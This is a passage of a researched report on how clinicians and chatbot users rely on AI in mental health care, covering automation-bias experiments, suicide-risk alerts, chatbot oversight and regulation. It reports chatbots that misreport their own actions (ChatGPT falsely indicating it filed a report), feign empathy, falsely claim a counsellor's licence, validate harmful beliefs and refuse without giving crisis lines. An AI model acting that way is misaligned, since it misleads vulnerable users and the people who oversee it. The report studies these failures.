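| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Heuristic | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored lowest, 0.262, when they received wrong recommendations with feature-based explanations. That is significantly below the 0.357 they scored without any recommendation, but not significantly different from the 0.298 they scored with wrong recommendations that had no explanation. The data are therefore consistent with the idea that a list of patient features makes bad advice more convincing, but they don't prove it, although summaries of the experiment sometimes present them as proof. They are better evidence that such a list doesn't protect clinicians from bad advice.

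Clinicians were also about as confident with wrong advice or none as with correct advice, so a hospital could not have used their confidence to tell when the software was misleading them. They rated wrong recommendations slightly less helpful than correct ones (3.40 against 3.52 on a five-point scale), so some may have sensed a problem.

The setting was artificial, since participants treated imaginary patients online for a $20 gift card and a wrong choice could not harm anyone. All five specialists worked in the northeastern United States. The low score without advice probably also reflects disagreement among psychiatrists about which antidepressant to try next.

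### Is agreement with experts the right goal?

In *When is accuracy off-target?*, a letter to the journal that published the experiment, McCradden (2021) questioned whether a drug choice can simply be right or wrong. The best antidepressant for someone depends on which side effects they can tolerate, whether they might take an overdose and what they can afford. A clinician who prescribes a cheaper drug than the experts would have chosen has not obviously made a mistake. She considers diagnosis different because whether a patient has a disease doesn't depend on the patient's preferences.

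McCradden also suggests why feature-based explanations might mislead. The simulated model estimated only how likely a patient was to stay on each drug. But an explanation that cites the patient's own history resembles a clinician's reasoning, so a reader may assume that the model accounts for everything a clinician would consider. She wants clinicians to treat the estimate as one input among several, and to be accountable for helping the patient rather than for being accurate.

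As evidence that this is possible, she cites the participants who called themselves "extremely familiar" with machine learning. They chose the recommended drug 5 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for those who were not familiar with it at all. Yet clinicians with more familiarity rated the recommendations as more useful and were more confident in their own choices. She suggests they may have valued the information without letting it determine their decisions.

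Her letter doesn't mention that, in the same analysis, clinicians with more familiarity were less accurate (r = −0.188). Accuracy here only meant agreement with five experts, but the scenarios gave clinicians little good reason to choose differently, since they described no patient's preferences or finances. They did describe medical conditions that made some drugs a poor choice, and a clinician who disagreed with the experts because they overlooked one of these conditions would not be helping the patient.

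Clinicians' familiarity with machine learning correlates only weakly with their accuracy, explaining less than 4 percent of the variation. Clinicians also rated their own familiarity, and some may have been overconfident. One in five chose the highest rating, which seems high for a group made up mostly of psychiatrists in 2019. The experiment is poor evidence that understanding machine learning leads clinicians to use it well.

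McCradden's view that a psychiatrist is accountable for helping her patient, not for agreeing with a panel, doesn't depend on what the experiment found. But to help the patient with heart disease, she has to notice that venlafaxine is a bad idea, and nobody has shown that thinking of the model as one input makes her more likely to notice.

### Does experience protect clinicians?

In the 2026 preprint *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues tested software that reads a child's medical notes, underlines behaviours relevant to autism and suggests whether the child meets the diagnostic criteria. Twenty-one clinicians, about half of whom had finished their medical training, each judged two real cases with the software and two without. They were right 57 percent of the time with the software and 67 percent without, a difference that could easily be due to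 chance in such a small group.

When the software was wrong, the trainees were never right, while the fully trained clinicians were right two-thirds of the time. Only two of the cases had a wrong suggestion, and the published percentages imply that these results rest on about four decisions by trainees and six by trained clinicians, so they are a reason to run a larger study. As in the antidepressant experiment, participants' confidence did not indicate whether the software was wrong, since it was high either way.

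*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, reports a similar pattern on a larger scale outside psychiatry. In the experiment, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 percent to 46 percent. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misclassified more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. They did so even though they could check the image themselves, which a psychiatrist cannot do with a risk score.

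Clinicians can miss many of a system's errors and still do better with it overall. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a Swedish trial in which AI support raised cancer detection in breast screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Evidence of harm, including the mammography experiment, came from smaller or non-randomised studies.

The benefits did not extend to open-ended diagnosis, which is closer to psychiatric work. In the only randomised trial of such diagnosis that Sánchez found, physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76 percent, and those without it scored 74 percent. The model alone scored 92 percent. Newer models are more capable, but GPT-4 already scored much higher than the physicians, and access to it barely improved their scores.

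### Do explanations help?

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of health professionals using AI, each with at least 30 participants. Thirteen of the studies measured whether explanations changed performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

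This count gives small and large experiments equal weight, and the studies used different kinds of explanation. Most of the 45 studies concerned medical images or video, only two took place in real clinical settings, and only one recruited participants described as mental health professionals. Still, the count shows that explanations don't always make clinicians better at using AI.

Two studies found that explanations led clinicians to accept more correct advice. In three, explanations did more harm when the advice was wrong, because they persuaded people to accept it. But two others found that an explanation of wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust in the system, as it should. Jackson and colleagues conclude that designers should aim for "appropriate trust", meaning that clinicians rely on a system when that is warranted and not otherwise.

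A smaller experiment, with 23 health professionals, shows how both effects can occur with the same tool. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) tested software that advised whether to admit patients with both cancer and COVID-19. Participants judged five cases with only a score and a recommendation, then five more with a chart of contributing factors. Each set included a patient the software wrongly recommended sending home, because its advice was based only on COVID-19 and left out emergencies caused by the cancer or its treatment.

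The explanations seemed to reduce automation bias and to help participants with cases they were unsure about. However, they strengthened confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, in a substantial number of participants. They also did little to help people understand the model's limits. This is unsurprising, since a chart of the factors in a COVID-19 score will not show a cancer emergency that the model never considered. The effect of the explanations is also hard to isolate, because everyone saw the explained cases last and may have become used to the tool by then.

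The wording of a language model's advice matters too. In the experiment reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, physicians who received a model's advice diagnosed more accurately overall than those without it. But those who saw its standard answer gained only 5 percentage points, and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses gained 2.5. Neither gain was statistically significant.

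Psychologists at an online clinic in Denmark were more positive about explanations. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed them while they tried a model on invented patient records. The model estimated which of four treatments suited each patient: those for depression, panic disorder, social phobia and a specific phobia. The psychologists liked seeing the factors for and against each prediction because this resembled their own reasoning, and they valued charts of the model's uncertainty.

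The psychologists did not trust the system for everything. They would use it for low-risk work, such as preparing for a patient interview, if safeguards such as suicide-risk flags were in place, and they wanted continuing data on its performance. These conditions are sensible, but Kelly and colleagues studied how trust forms, not whether the psychologists could tell good predictions from bad ones. Clinicians may trust an explanation that resembles their own reasoning even when the prediction is wrong, which is the danger McCradden described.

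### Pop-ups and icons

Clinicians can catch an error in an alert only if they see the alert. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of two suicide-risk alerts in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. These clinics did not routinely ask every patient about suicide, although some neurological conditions, such as Huntington's disease, carry a higher risk.

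When a patient checked in, a model estimated the probability of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. If the probability was at least 2 percent, the records system showed the clinician one of two alerts, chosen at random. The interruptive alert was a pop-up, and the passive alert was a short notice, "elevated suicide risk score", in the panel that summarised the patient's details. Of 7,732 visits over six months, 596 met the threshold.

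Clinicians decided to assess the patient's suicide risk in 42 percent of visits with a pop-up and 4 percent of visits with the passive notice. They documented an assessment in 22 percent of visits with a pop-up and 4 percent with the passive notice. In the same clinics a year earlier, the documented rate had been 8 percent. So the passive notice was close to useless, and nearly half of the decisions to assess a patient after a pop-up led to no documented assessment.

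The trial measured whether clinicians responded to an alert, but not whether their decision was correct. A clinician who dismissed a pop-up may have ignored a patient in danger or correctly recognised a false alarm. Hospital staff can also define an alert's success differently. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* found that administrators judged an alert by whether it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations, while the clinicians who received the alerts wanted to know whether it changed patients' care.

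The model behind the alerts probably overestimated the risk in these clinics by a wide margin. It gave these 561 patients an average risk of a little over 3 percent, which would mean about 19 suicide attempts within 30 days, but Walsh and colleagues found no record of any attempts or suicidal thoughts. Some attempts may have gone unrecorded, for example because the patient went to another hospital. Screening can hardly explain the result, because clinicians assessed so few patients in the passive group.

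### Five thousand alarms

As in the earlier detention example, even a much better model would produce mostly false alarms, because the event it predicts is rare. Suppose a health system scores 100,000 patients, of whom 200 will attempt suicide in the next three months. Assume that the model flags half of those 200 people (a sensitivity of 50 percent) and correctly leaves 95 percent of the others unflagged (a specificity of 95 percent). Then:

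- It flags 100 of the 200 people who will attempt suicide.
- It also flags 5 percent of the other 99,800, or 4,990 people.
- Of the 5,090 alarms, about 2 percent are correct.

If a clinician spends ten minutes on each alarm, the reviews take about 848 hours, or 21 weeks of full-time work, which is eight and a half hours for each correct alarm. The reviews may still be worthwhile, because some of the other 4,990 people will also need help.

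The reviewer's task also makes errors hard to catch. If she dismissed every alarm without reading it, she would be right 98 percent of the time. After a few hundred false alarms, she may well start dismissing them out of habit. This is the opposite of automation bias, but it is just as dangerous for the people who need her attention.

She also never sees the 100 people the model missed. They are among the 94,910 patients it did not flag, and reviewing all of those records at ten minutes each would take nearly 16,000 hours. Human review of alarms can therefore correct the model's false alarms but not its misses. A higher threshold would reduce the number of alarms, but the model would miss more people, as REACH VET does with its very short lists.

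The reviewer also gets little chance to learn from experience. A clinician who reviews 200 alarms a year will see about four people who go on to attempt suicide. If she dismisses 100 of those alarms at random, on average about two of the people she dismissed will attempt suicide. If only one does, she cannot tell whether she has good judgement or was lucky. She may not even hear about the attempt, because it could happen months later and in another city.

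Effective help makes it even harder for clinicians to tell when the system is wrong. If a clinician calls a patient after an alarm and the call prevents a suicide attempt, the alarm will look false in the records.

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 Australian intensive-care doctors and nurses about software that gives up to eight hours' warning that a patient is getting worse. The researchers showed the clinicians cases in which two explanation methods gave different reasons for the same correct alert. The disagreement didn't bother the clinicians much as long as the alerts were accurate. The researchers conclude that explanations matter less as clinicians gain experience with a tool and learn how useful it is.

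A nurse can learn how reliable a warning about the next eight hours is, because she often finds out by the end of her shift whether it was right. A psychiatrist using a score for suicide risk over the next three months can't check it that quickly.

### Which remedies have researchers tested?

The most obvious remedy is to have clinicians decide for themselves before they see the system's output. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with members of the public, who judged how to make meals healthier. People relied less on wrong advice when the design forced them to think first, for example by asking for an initial decision, than when it simply showed them the advice and an explanation, but they liked the most effective designs least. According to *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming in a face matching task*, the evidence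 for using the AI only as a second opinion is preliminary. In that paper's own experiments, performance fell steeply when the AI was wrong.

Clinicians who decide before seeing the AI's suggestion may also become attached to their mistakes. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors looked for early disease in the gullet, made an initial decision and then saw the AI's suggestion. In 8 percent of cases, a correct suggestion led them to fix a wrong initial decision. In 16 percent, they disregarded a correct suggestion and ended up wrong. Only one of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed compared the two orders, and it found that clinicians did better when they saw the AI's recommendation first.

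These results can all be true, because whether a clinician should decide before seeing the software's answer depends on which of them is right more often when they disagree. Suppose they disagree about 30 patients, and the software is right about 20 of them. If she adopts its answer 80 percent of the time, regardless of which of them is right, she gets 18 patients right. If deciding first lowers that to 50 percent, she gets 15 right. But if the software is right about only 10 of the 30, deciding first raises her total from 12 to 15.

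Deciding first is therefore a good precaution with a weak or untested system, but less clearly so with a strong one. It would help in both cases if it made clinicians better at recognising which disagreements to take seriously, rather than just more stubborn. The psychiatrist in the discharge case, for example, kept to her decision but took the high score seriously enough to make a phone call.

Another remedy is to change how the software presents its advice. Hammaad Adam and colleagues tested this in a mental health setting in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022). They showed 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline and asked whether to send medical help or the police. Without advice, participants treated callers of different races and religions alike. When they received instructions from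 a biased model, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

When the same biased model only flagged a risk of violence, without recommending an action, participants' decisions stayed unbiased. This is encouraging for psychiatry because a hospital can reword an alert without replacing the model. It also suggests that a suicide-risk tool should display "please review this patient" rather than "admit". But participants based their decisions on written summaries, and a busy clinician might come to treat a flag as an instruction.

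Warnings about mistakes may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports three experiments in which participants classified tissue samples for imaginary diseases with the help of a biased AI system. Warning participants about errors made them less likely to take on the system's bias. The researchers invented the diseases to keep prior knowledge from affecting the results, so participants had no clinical experience to draw on. It is unclear whether a warning would still work after a clinician had seen it every day for a year.

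Telling clinicians how certain the system is has had mixed results. Jackson and colleagues describe one study in which showing certainty improved diagnosis overall but worsened performance when the displayed certainty was high. A wrong answer shown with high certainty is dangerous because it discourages people from checking. In another study, explanations of low-certainty recommendations helped experts but not less experienced clinicians, who arguably needed the help more.

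Training is the easiest remedy for organisations to introduce. Leroy and colleagues recommend it for their autism software, but Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice from a model still misled physicians who had been trained in AI literacy. The training was not enough to prevent these errors, but the trial cannot show whether it reduced them, because all the physicians had received it.

None of the 45 studies Jackson and colleagues reviewed tested giving clinicians feedback on their own performance and the system's. For suicide risk, a hospital would probably have to create this feedback artificially, for example by mixing old cases with known outcomes into a reviewer's workload and telling her afterwards which ones she got right.

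## What takes the clinician's place when someone uses a chatbot alone?

A psychiatrist who doubts a risk score can check the patient's records, call a relative and write down her reasons. Someone who asks a chatbot whether their medication is making them worse has to judge the reply alone, and may be too frightened or exhausted to judge it well. No licensed professional reads the exchange, and nobody has a duty to follow up.

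Many people use chatbots with no clinician present. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) cites a survey in which almost half of the respondents who said they had a mental disorder had used a chatbot. Some also see a therapist, who will usually hear about a conversation only if the client mentions it. People use both general products, such as ChatGPT and Claude, and apps designed only for psychological support, such as Ash. The specialised apps may give better replies, but users still mostly read those replies alone.

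### Treatment without a prescription

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, a collection of expert answers to policy questions, describes two ways of using a language model as therapy. In the first, a licensed clinician prescribes the chatbot, monitors whether it works and deals with any harm. In the second, the person uses it without a clinician, and regulators would treat it like an over-the-counter medicine, for example by checking the company's claims. Some chatbots already have this status in practice, without formal approval or rigorous testing.

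A chatbot used alone has fewer safeguards than a drug sold without a prescription. In the United States, a company that wants to sell such a drug generally has to show that people can use it safely by following the label, and every tablet is the same. A chatbot writes a new reply to each message, and its developer doesn't usually have to show that a depressed person can tell its good advice from its bad advice.

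Even when a company publishes information about its chatbot's limits, users may not find it. In *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots*, Haran, Thatikonda and colleagues (2026) developed a checklist from 43 earlier studies and applied it to Woebot, a mental health chatbot. Woebot's website acknowledged that the app was unsuitable for crises, but the company often placed crucial information deep within its resources and gave no statistics on the accuracy of the chatbot's replies.

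A company can also describe its chatbot as a friend or companion. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, the chatbot might then need much less human oversight, although safety concerns would remain. The amount of oversight could therefore depend on a description that a distressed user may never have read.

The Academy's contributors disagree about whether a human must always be involved. Arthur Kleinman, a psychiatrist and anthropologist, thinks one must. Hank Greely, a law professor, thinks it is foolish to say "always" about such a fast-moving field, and would drop the requirement if a chatbot's promoters could prove that it worked at least as well without one. For now the two positions lead to the same policy, because nobody has supplied that proof.

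### Does distress call for a higher standard?

Pendse and colleagues draw on psychological research to argue that people in severe distress need more interpretability than other chatbot users do. Distress can make it harder to take in new information and easier to jump to conclusions. People may read neutral remarks as negative or as about themselves. They may also be quicker to accept what they are told as fact and act on it, especially when it seems to come from an authority.

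A chatbot can gain authority with a user through months of good answers on unrelated topics, such as spreadsheets or screenplays. In one case Pendse and colleagues cite, a woman stopped taking her medication after a chatbot told her she "wasn't actually schizophrenic". Users in distress may follow such a reply as an instruction, though they might treat it as one opinion when calm.

Adding more information to the reply might not help. Developers have designed most explanation methods for experts, and Pendse and colleagues cite a count in which fewer than 1 percent of papers on explainable AI tested whether people could understand the explanations. A long account of the model's reasoning could just make the reply look more authoritative, and some of the experiments with clinicians found the same problem.

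Pendse and colleagues therefore propose "reflective interpretability", which has three parts:

1. Users can make sense of how the model produced its replies.
2. Users know the limits of the support it can give, and what will trigger those limits.
3. The design encourages users to reflect on replies and interpret them in ways that serve their long-term well-being.

The third part goes beyond what most writers mean by interpretability. Pendse and colleagues include it because therapy depends on clients working out what their experiences mean.

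The evidence for their starting point is indirect. One study they cite, for example, measured how suggestible American special forces personnel became under the stress of interrogation. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) lists as an open question whether people in acute distress are especially prone to illusions about a chatbot's understanding and neutrality. This seems likely, but to find out, researchers would have to study distressed people while they use chatbots.

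The argument also creates a problem for the proposal. If distress makes new information hard to take in, a person in crisis would struggle to reflect on how a language model works. This is a reason to keep messages very short and to let people make choices while they are well.

### Four strategies from mental health care

The first strategy is role induction, in which therapists explain their role, normally at the start of therapy. A chatbot could do this when a conversation turns to mental health. For example, a man who normally uses a chatbot for his accounts might ask whether he really has bipolar disorder, because he feels fine and wants to stop taking lithium. The chatbot could reply, "I'm a program that generates text from patterns in my training data, and I don't know your history. I can't tell you whether your diagnosis is right or whether to stop lithium. I can help you work out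 what's bothering you about it, or write questions for your psychiatrist. Which would you prefer?"

He chooses the questions, and the software stores his choice. When he asks again the next evening whether he could skip a few doses, the chatbot reminds him that he wanted help preparing for the appointment and suggests he call the clinic before changing anything. He now knows why it won't answer his question. In the interview studies that Pendse and colleagues review, users felt shocked and rejected when a chatbot refused to discuss something without a clear reason, and some rewrote their prompts to get around the restriction.

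The message gives him transparency about the system, but it doesn't explain any particular reply. If he asked why the chatbot had suggested one question rather than another, he would get a plausible answer that might not reflect how the chatbot made that choice.

The second strategy adapts the advance directive, a document in which people who have repeated mental health crises set out how they want others to treat them during the next one. A chatbot user could describe the signs that they were becoming unwell and name people they trust. If those signs appeared, the chatbot might suggest calling one of them. Pendse and colleagues hope this would also keep users from becoming dependent on the chatbot. Of the four strategies, it best fits their claim about distress, since the user does most of the thinking beforehand. But someone who first becomes unwell while using a chatbot may have had no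 reason to write a directive.

The third strategy is intervention titration. Psychiatrists titrate a drug by adjusting the dose according to how the patient responds. A chatbot could ask which approaches were helping and show how the conversation might have gone under a different type of therapy. Many users already experiment this way. One person outside the United States said that talking to a chatbot felt like talking to someone in California. Titration would make it easier to change that style, but a user may prefer the style that challenges them least. A psychiatrist adjusting a dose relies on her own expertise as well as the patient's response.

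The fourth strategy is recourse. Pendse and colleagues describe a man who felt that ChatGPT had misled him into delusions about saving the world and tried to report this to OpenAI. ChatGPT falsely indicated that it had filed a report for him. When he contacted the support team, he received standard replies about personalisation settings and the tendency of models to make things up. Pendse and colleagues want a central place for such reports, with staff who investigate what went wrong and tell the user why it may have happened. Recourse is the only one of the four strategies that would make a person accountable to the user, though not until after the harm has occurred.

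All four are proposals, and researchers have not yet tested whether they protect anyone. They could also do harm by driving people away. Many users turn to chatbots because they can start typing at once, and some have no other support. If a form or a long notice makes someone close the app during a crisis, it leaves them with less help than they had before.

Pendse and colleagues also warn against showing users the model's raw reasoning. A line such as "my next step is to persuade the user to shift their beliefs" could make someone feel manipulated. They suggest measuring whether new features increase users' sense of agency and whether people remain willing to use the service. A trial would also need to follow people who stop using the service to learn whether they turn to anyone else, such as a friend.

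### The Brown University study

Many people try to turn a general chatbot into a therapist by telling it to act like one. Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examined the results in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*. The 18-month study, led from Brown University, had two parts.

In the first part, seven peer counsellors wrote instructions for several models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Llama, and then held 110 counselling sessions with them. The counsellors were trained in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people examine and change unhelpful thoughts. They met in 60 focus groups to discuss what they saw in the sessions.

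In the second part, the researchers took publicly available sessions between clients and human counsellors, and had a model write its own replies to the clients' messages. Three licensed psychologists reviewed 27 of these simulated sessions. From both parts, the researchers identified 15 risks and matched them to professional standards, chiefly those of the American Psychological Association:

| Group | Risks |
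|---|---|
| Lack of contextual adaptation | Applying one method rigidly; dismissing the user's lived experience |
| Poor therapeutic collaboration | Dominating the conversation; imposing solutions; validating unhealthy beliefs; wrongly suggesting that users cause their own problems |
| Deceptive empathy | Using phrases such as "I understand"; posing as a companion to build a bond |
| Unfair discrimination | Gender bias; cultural bias; religious bias |
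| Lack of safety and crisis management | Leaving less knowledgeable users more exposed to bad replies; handling crises badly; failing to recognise limits and refer the user on; refusing to continue on sensitive topics |

In one simulated session, a client said she felt her father wished she had never been born. The model expressed sympathy for her pain and called it a heavy burden, but did not question the belief. The psychologists thought this response reinforced the belief, which a CBT therapist would normally have helped her examine. In another session, a client who had talked about rejection wrote that they felt lonely and depressed. The model replied that it could not help and recommended talking to a professional or someone they trusted, but gave no crisis line.

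The risk to less knowledgeable users is the most relevant to interpretability. One peer counsellor, who had clinical training and had spent months writing prompts, noticed plenty of the chatbot's mistakes but felt "knowledgeable enough to redirect it in the right direction". A person who has never seen good therapy may not realise when a warm, fluent reply is poor care.

The study is good evidence that these failures occur, but it doesn't measure how often. The clients in the simulated sessions had been talking to a human and could not react to the model's replies, so the psychologists could not see whether a bad reply would derail the conversation or the client would simply object. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and companies have since released much more capable ones. Some of the 15 risks are more debatable than others. Almost anyone would agree that a suicidal person needs a crisis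 line, but "I understand" also counts as deceptive, whatever effect it has on the user.

All three psychologists worked in one country, and Iftikhar and colleagues caution that ethical standards vary. *When Support Crosses the Line* (2026) examines the same question using scenarios based on Chinese professional codes. It assesses whether a model's reply properly distinguishes counselling from diagnosis and treatment, and when the model should refer the user elsewhere.

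In Brown University's *New study* (2025), Iftikhar acknowledges that human therapists make the same kinds of mistakes, but she sees accountability as the difference. A governing board can discipline a therapist, and a client can sue for malpractice, but there was no established system for either when a language model acted as the counsellor.

A Character.AI chatbot called "Therapist" claimed to be a licensed counsellor and had taken part in more than 40 million conversations, with a small disclaimer that everything it said should be treated as fiction. Because it had no licence, a board could not discipline it by revoking one, as it could with a human therapist. Iftikhar and colleagues suggest certifying mental health chatbots, auditing them regularly, penalising companies that break the rules and having a trained professional monitor users for signs of distress.

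Licensing boards generally act on complaints about things that have already happened, so a board would not help someone at the moment they read a bad reply from a chatbot. But therapists know that the board exists, which gives them a reason to be careful with every client.

### Staff monitoring in the Therabot trial

The chatbot Therabot shows what human monitoring can involve. Researchers at Dartmouth College trained it on therapy dialogues they had developed with a psychiatrist and a psychologist. They then ran a randomised trial, which Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*.

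The Therabot trial enrolled 210 adults. According to Psychiatric News (2025), 106 had access to the chatbot and the others were on a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) gives the total as 106. Participants reported significant symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating, and those who used Therabot improved significantly.

In the Therabot trial, according to CrisisTalk, when a conversation suggested serious risk, the chatbot kept talking and tried to help with the crisis. A flashing button offered a direct connection to emergency services or a crisis line, while a member of the care team called or texted the participant to assess them. Staff stepped in 15 times during the trial over safety concerns and corrected 13 inappropriate replies.

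The results therefore apply to a chatbot supported by a care team. They are weak evidence of what would happen if a company released the same chatbot without that team. Because the comparison was with a waiting list, they also cannot show whether Therabot works as well as a therapist. Nicholas Jacobson, one of Therabot's developers, told the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that no generative AI is yet ready to work fully independently in mental health care.

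Participants in the trial had someone accountable for the chatbot. When staff corrected a reply, the participant learned that it was wrong, and perhaps why, although staff could not explain how the model had produced it. Of these arrangements, this one comes closest to providing both an explanation and an accountable person.

Staff oversight would be hard to provide at a large scale. If a service with a million similar users needed help at the same rate, its staff would have to step in about 140,000 times over safety and correct more than 120,000 replies. They would also have to read enough of the conversations to find these problems.

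### Companies that review conversations

Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, says in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences collection that the chatbot repeatedly told users that it was a robot, that it was not a crisis service and that no human would be reading their messages in real time. If the software detected worrying language, it directed the user to human services. Staff later examined possible safety problems, using conversations the software had flagged, surveys and users' reports. A committee chaired by a paid outside physician oversaw the process.

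Darcy reports that more than 1.5 million people used Woebot and that the company detected no serious adverse events. Among so many users, some almost certainly attempted suicide or were hospitalized during the period they used the app, whether or not it contributed. The lack of detected events therefore probably reflects how little a company can find out about its users' lives. Trained writers also prepared much of what Woebot said, so its safety record is a poor guide to the safety of chatbots that generate every reply.

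Woebot's users were told honestly what the service was, but not why they received a particular reply. The committee could make the company fix a fault, but a user who had been badly advised might not hear from it. Darcy warns that when proper safety work is very slow and expensive, companies may be tempted to operate as if they were unregulated.

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI said that human reviewers examined conversations in which a user seemed to be planning to harm someone else, and could refer the case to the police. The company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls, under which a small team would review signs of acute distress in a teenager's conversations and could alert the parents.

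The number of users helps explain why companies rely heavily on automated responses. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people a week. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each person, they would need 200,000 hours a week, the work of 5,000 full-time staff.

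Reviewers may get help to someone in danger, but they work for the company and do not explain the chatbot's replies. The user may not know the reviewers exist. Having strangers read such conversations also reduces confidentiality.

### Crisis referrals in companion-chatbot laws

Companion-chatbot laws apply where no therapist is involved, unlike the state laws on therapists' use of AI. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies that offer AI companions to have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. Companies must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation.

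California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and self-harm that includes crisis referrals. Companies must publish the procedure and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

These laws would have required the chatbot that left the lonely client without a crisis line to provide one, at least if it counted as a companion and the client had mentioned suicide or self-harm. The psychologist who reviewed that session also thought the chatbot should have responded with compassion and explained the limits of its training. A company could satisfy the referral rule with a refusal and a link, but the user might still feel abandoned.

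The laws therefore give users no explanation of a chatbot's replies. A crisis-line counsellor will talk to them but cannot answer for what the chatbot wrote. The company must answer to the state for following the procedure, and in California perhaps to the user in court. This accountability is narrow, because someone whom a chatbot persuades to stop taking medication may never mention suicide and so never trigger a referral.

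Xin Yanyan (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, sees this narrowness as typical of the American approach. In Xin's account, New York and California let adults decide what kind of relationship they want with a chatbot and intervene only for extreme dangers such as suicide. China assumes that users are vulnerable and regulates the relationship itself.

### China's rules on human-like AI

Five Chinese agencies issued rules on human-like AI services in April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). They cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction to the public in China. Just Security notes that ordinary customer service and question-and-answer tools are exempt. The rules clearly cover companion apps, but it is less clear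 whether they apply when someone confides in a general assistant designed for office work.

China's draft rules of December 2025 went furthest towards replacing the missing clinician. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026), the draft would have required a human to take over the conversation in a suicidal crisis and the company to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* describes Article 13 of the final rules more generally, as a duty to promptly identify and respond to risks to users. That description does not establish that a human must take over, so the draft's requirement may not have survived.

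If a person takes over, the user can ask what the chatbot meant and get an answer from someone who has read the conversation, though that person may have no clinical training. If the company can respond with an automated message instead, the user is in much the same position as a user in New York.

In either case, the company has to answer to the authorities. Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that providers are liable if they don't comply. The main duties in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) are content requirements, safety assessments, measures against addiction and extra protection for minors and elderly people. None of these requires providers to explain a reply to the person who received it.

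The extra protection also depends on a rather crude idea of who is vulnerable. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the rules for using a single criterion and propose taking mental condition into account. A healthy 70-year-old may get more protection than a 30-year-old who is becoming psychotic. But to protect the 30-year-old, a company would first have to find out that he was ill, by asking him or by inferring it from what he had told the chatbot.

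## Who answers when someone is harmed?

Clinicians' oversight and companies' monitoring are meant to prevent harm. When they fail, a patient or a bereaved family may want compensation and an explanation, and a court or an insurer has to decide who must provide them. AI makes this harder because several organisations usually contributed to the output, and the person closest to the harm may have had the least control over it.

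### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that nobody may be responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do. He starts from the ordinary view that people are to blame for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can influence it. A lift's manufacturer meets this condition, and so does an engineer who ignores the maintenance manual. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory changes its behaviour in response to what it encounters. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do, so neither has enough control to deserve the blame. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

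Matthias's argument applies better to some mental health AI than to others. A suicide-risk model usually stays the same between updates, so a hospital can estimate how often it is wrong by testing it on past patients' records. Nobody can predict which patients it will misjudge, just as a drug company can't predict which patients will suffer a rare side effect, but we still expect the company to know the rate. A chatbot is closer to what Matthias had in mind, because it writes new replies that no person chose. But even if the company didn't control a particular reply, people there decided how much to test the chatbot, when to release it and whether it should discuss suicide at all.

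Even when responsibility is unclear, somebody often gets the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish calls this operator a "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

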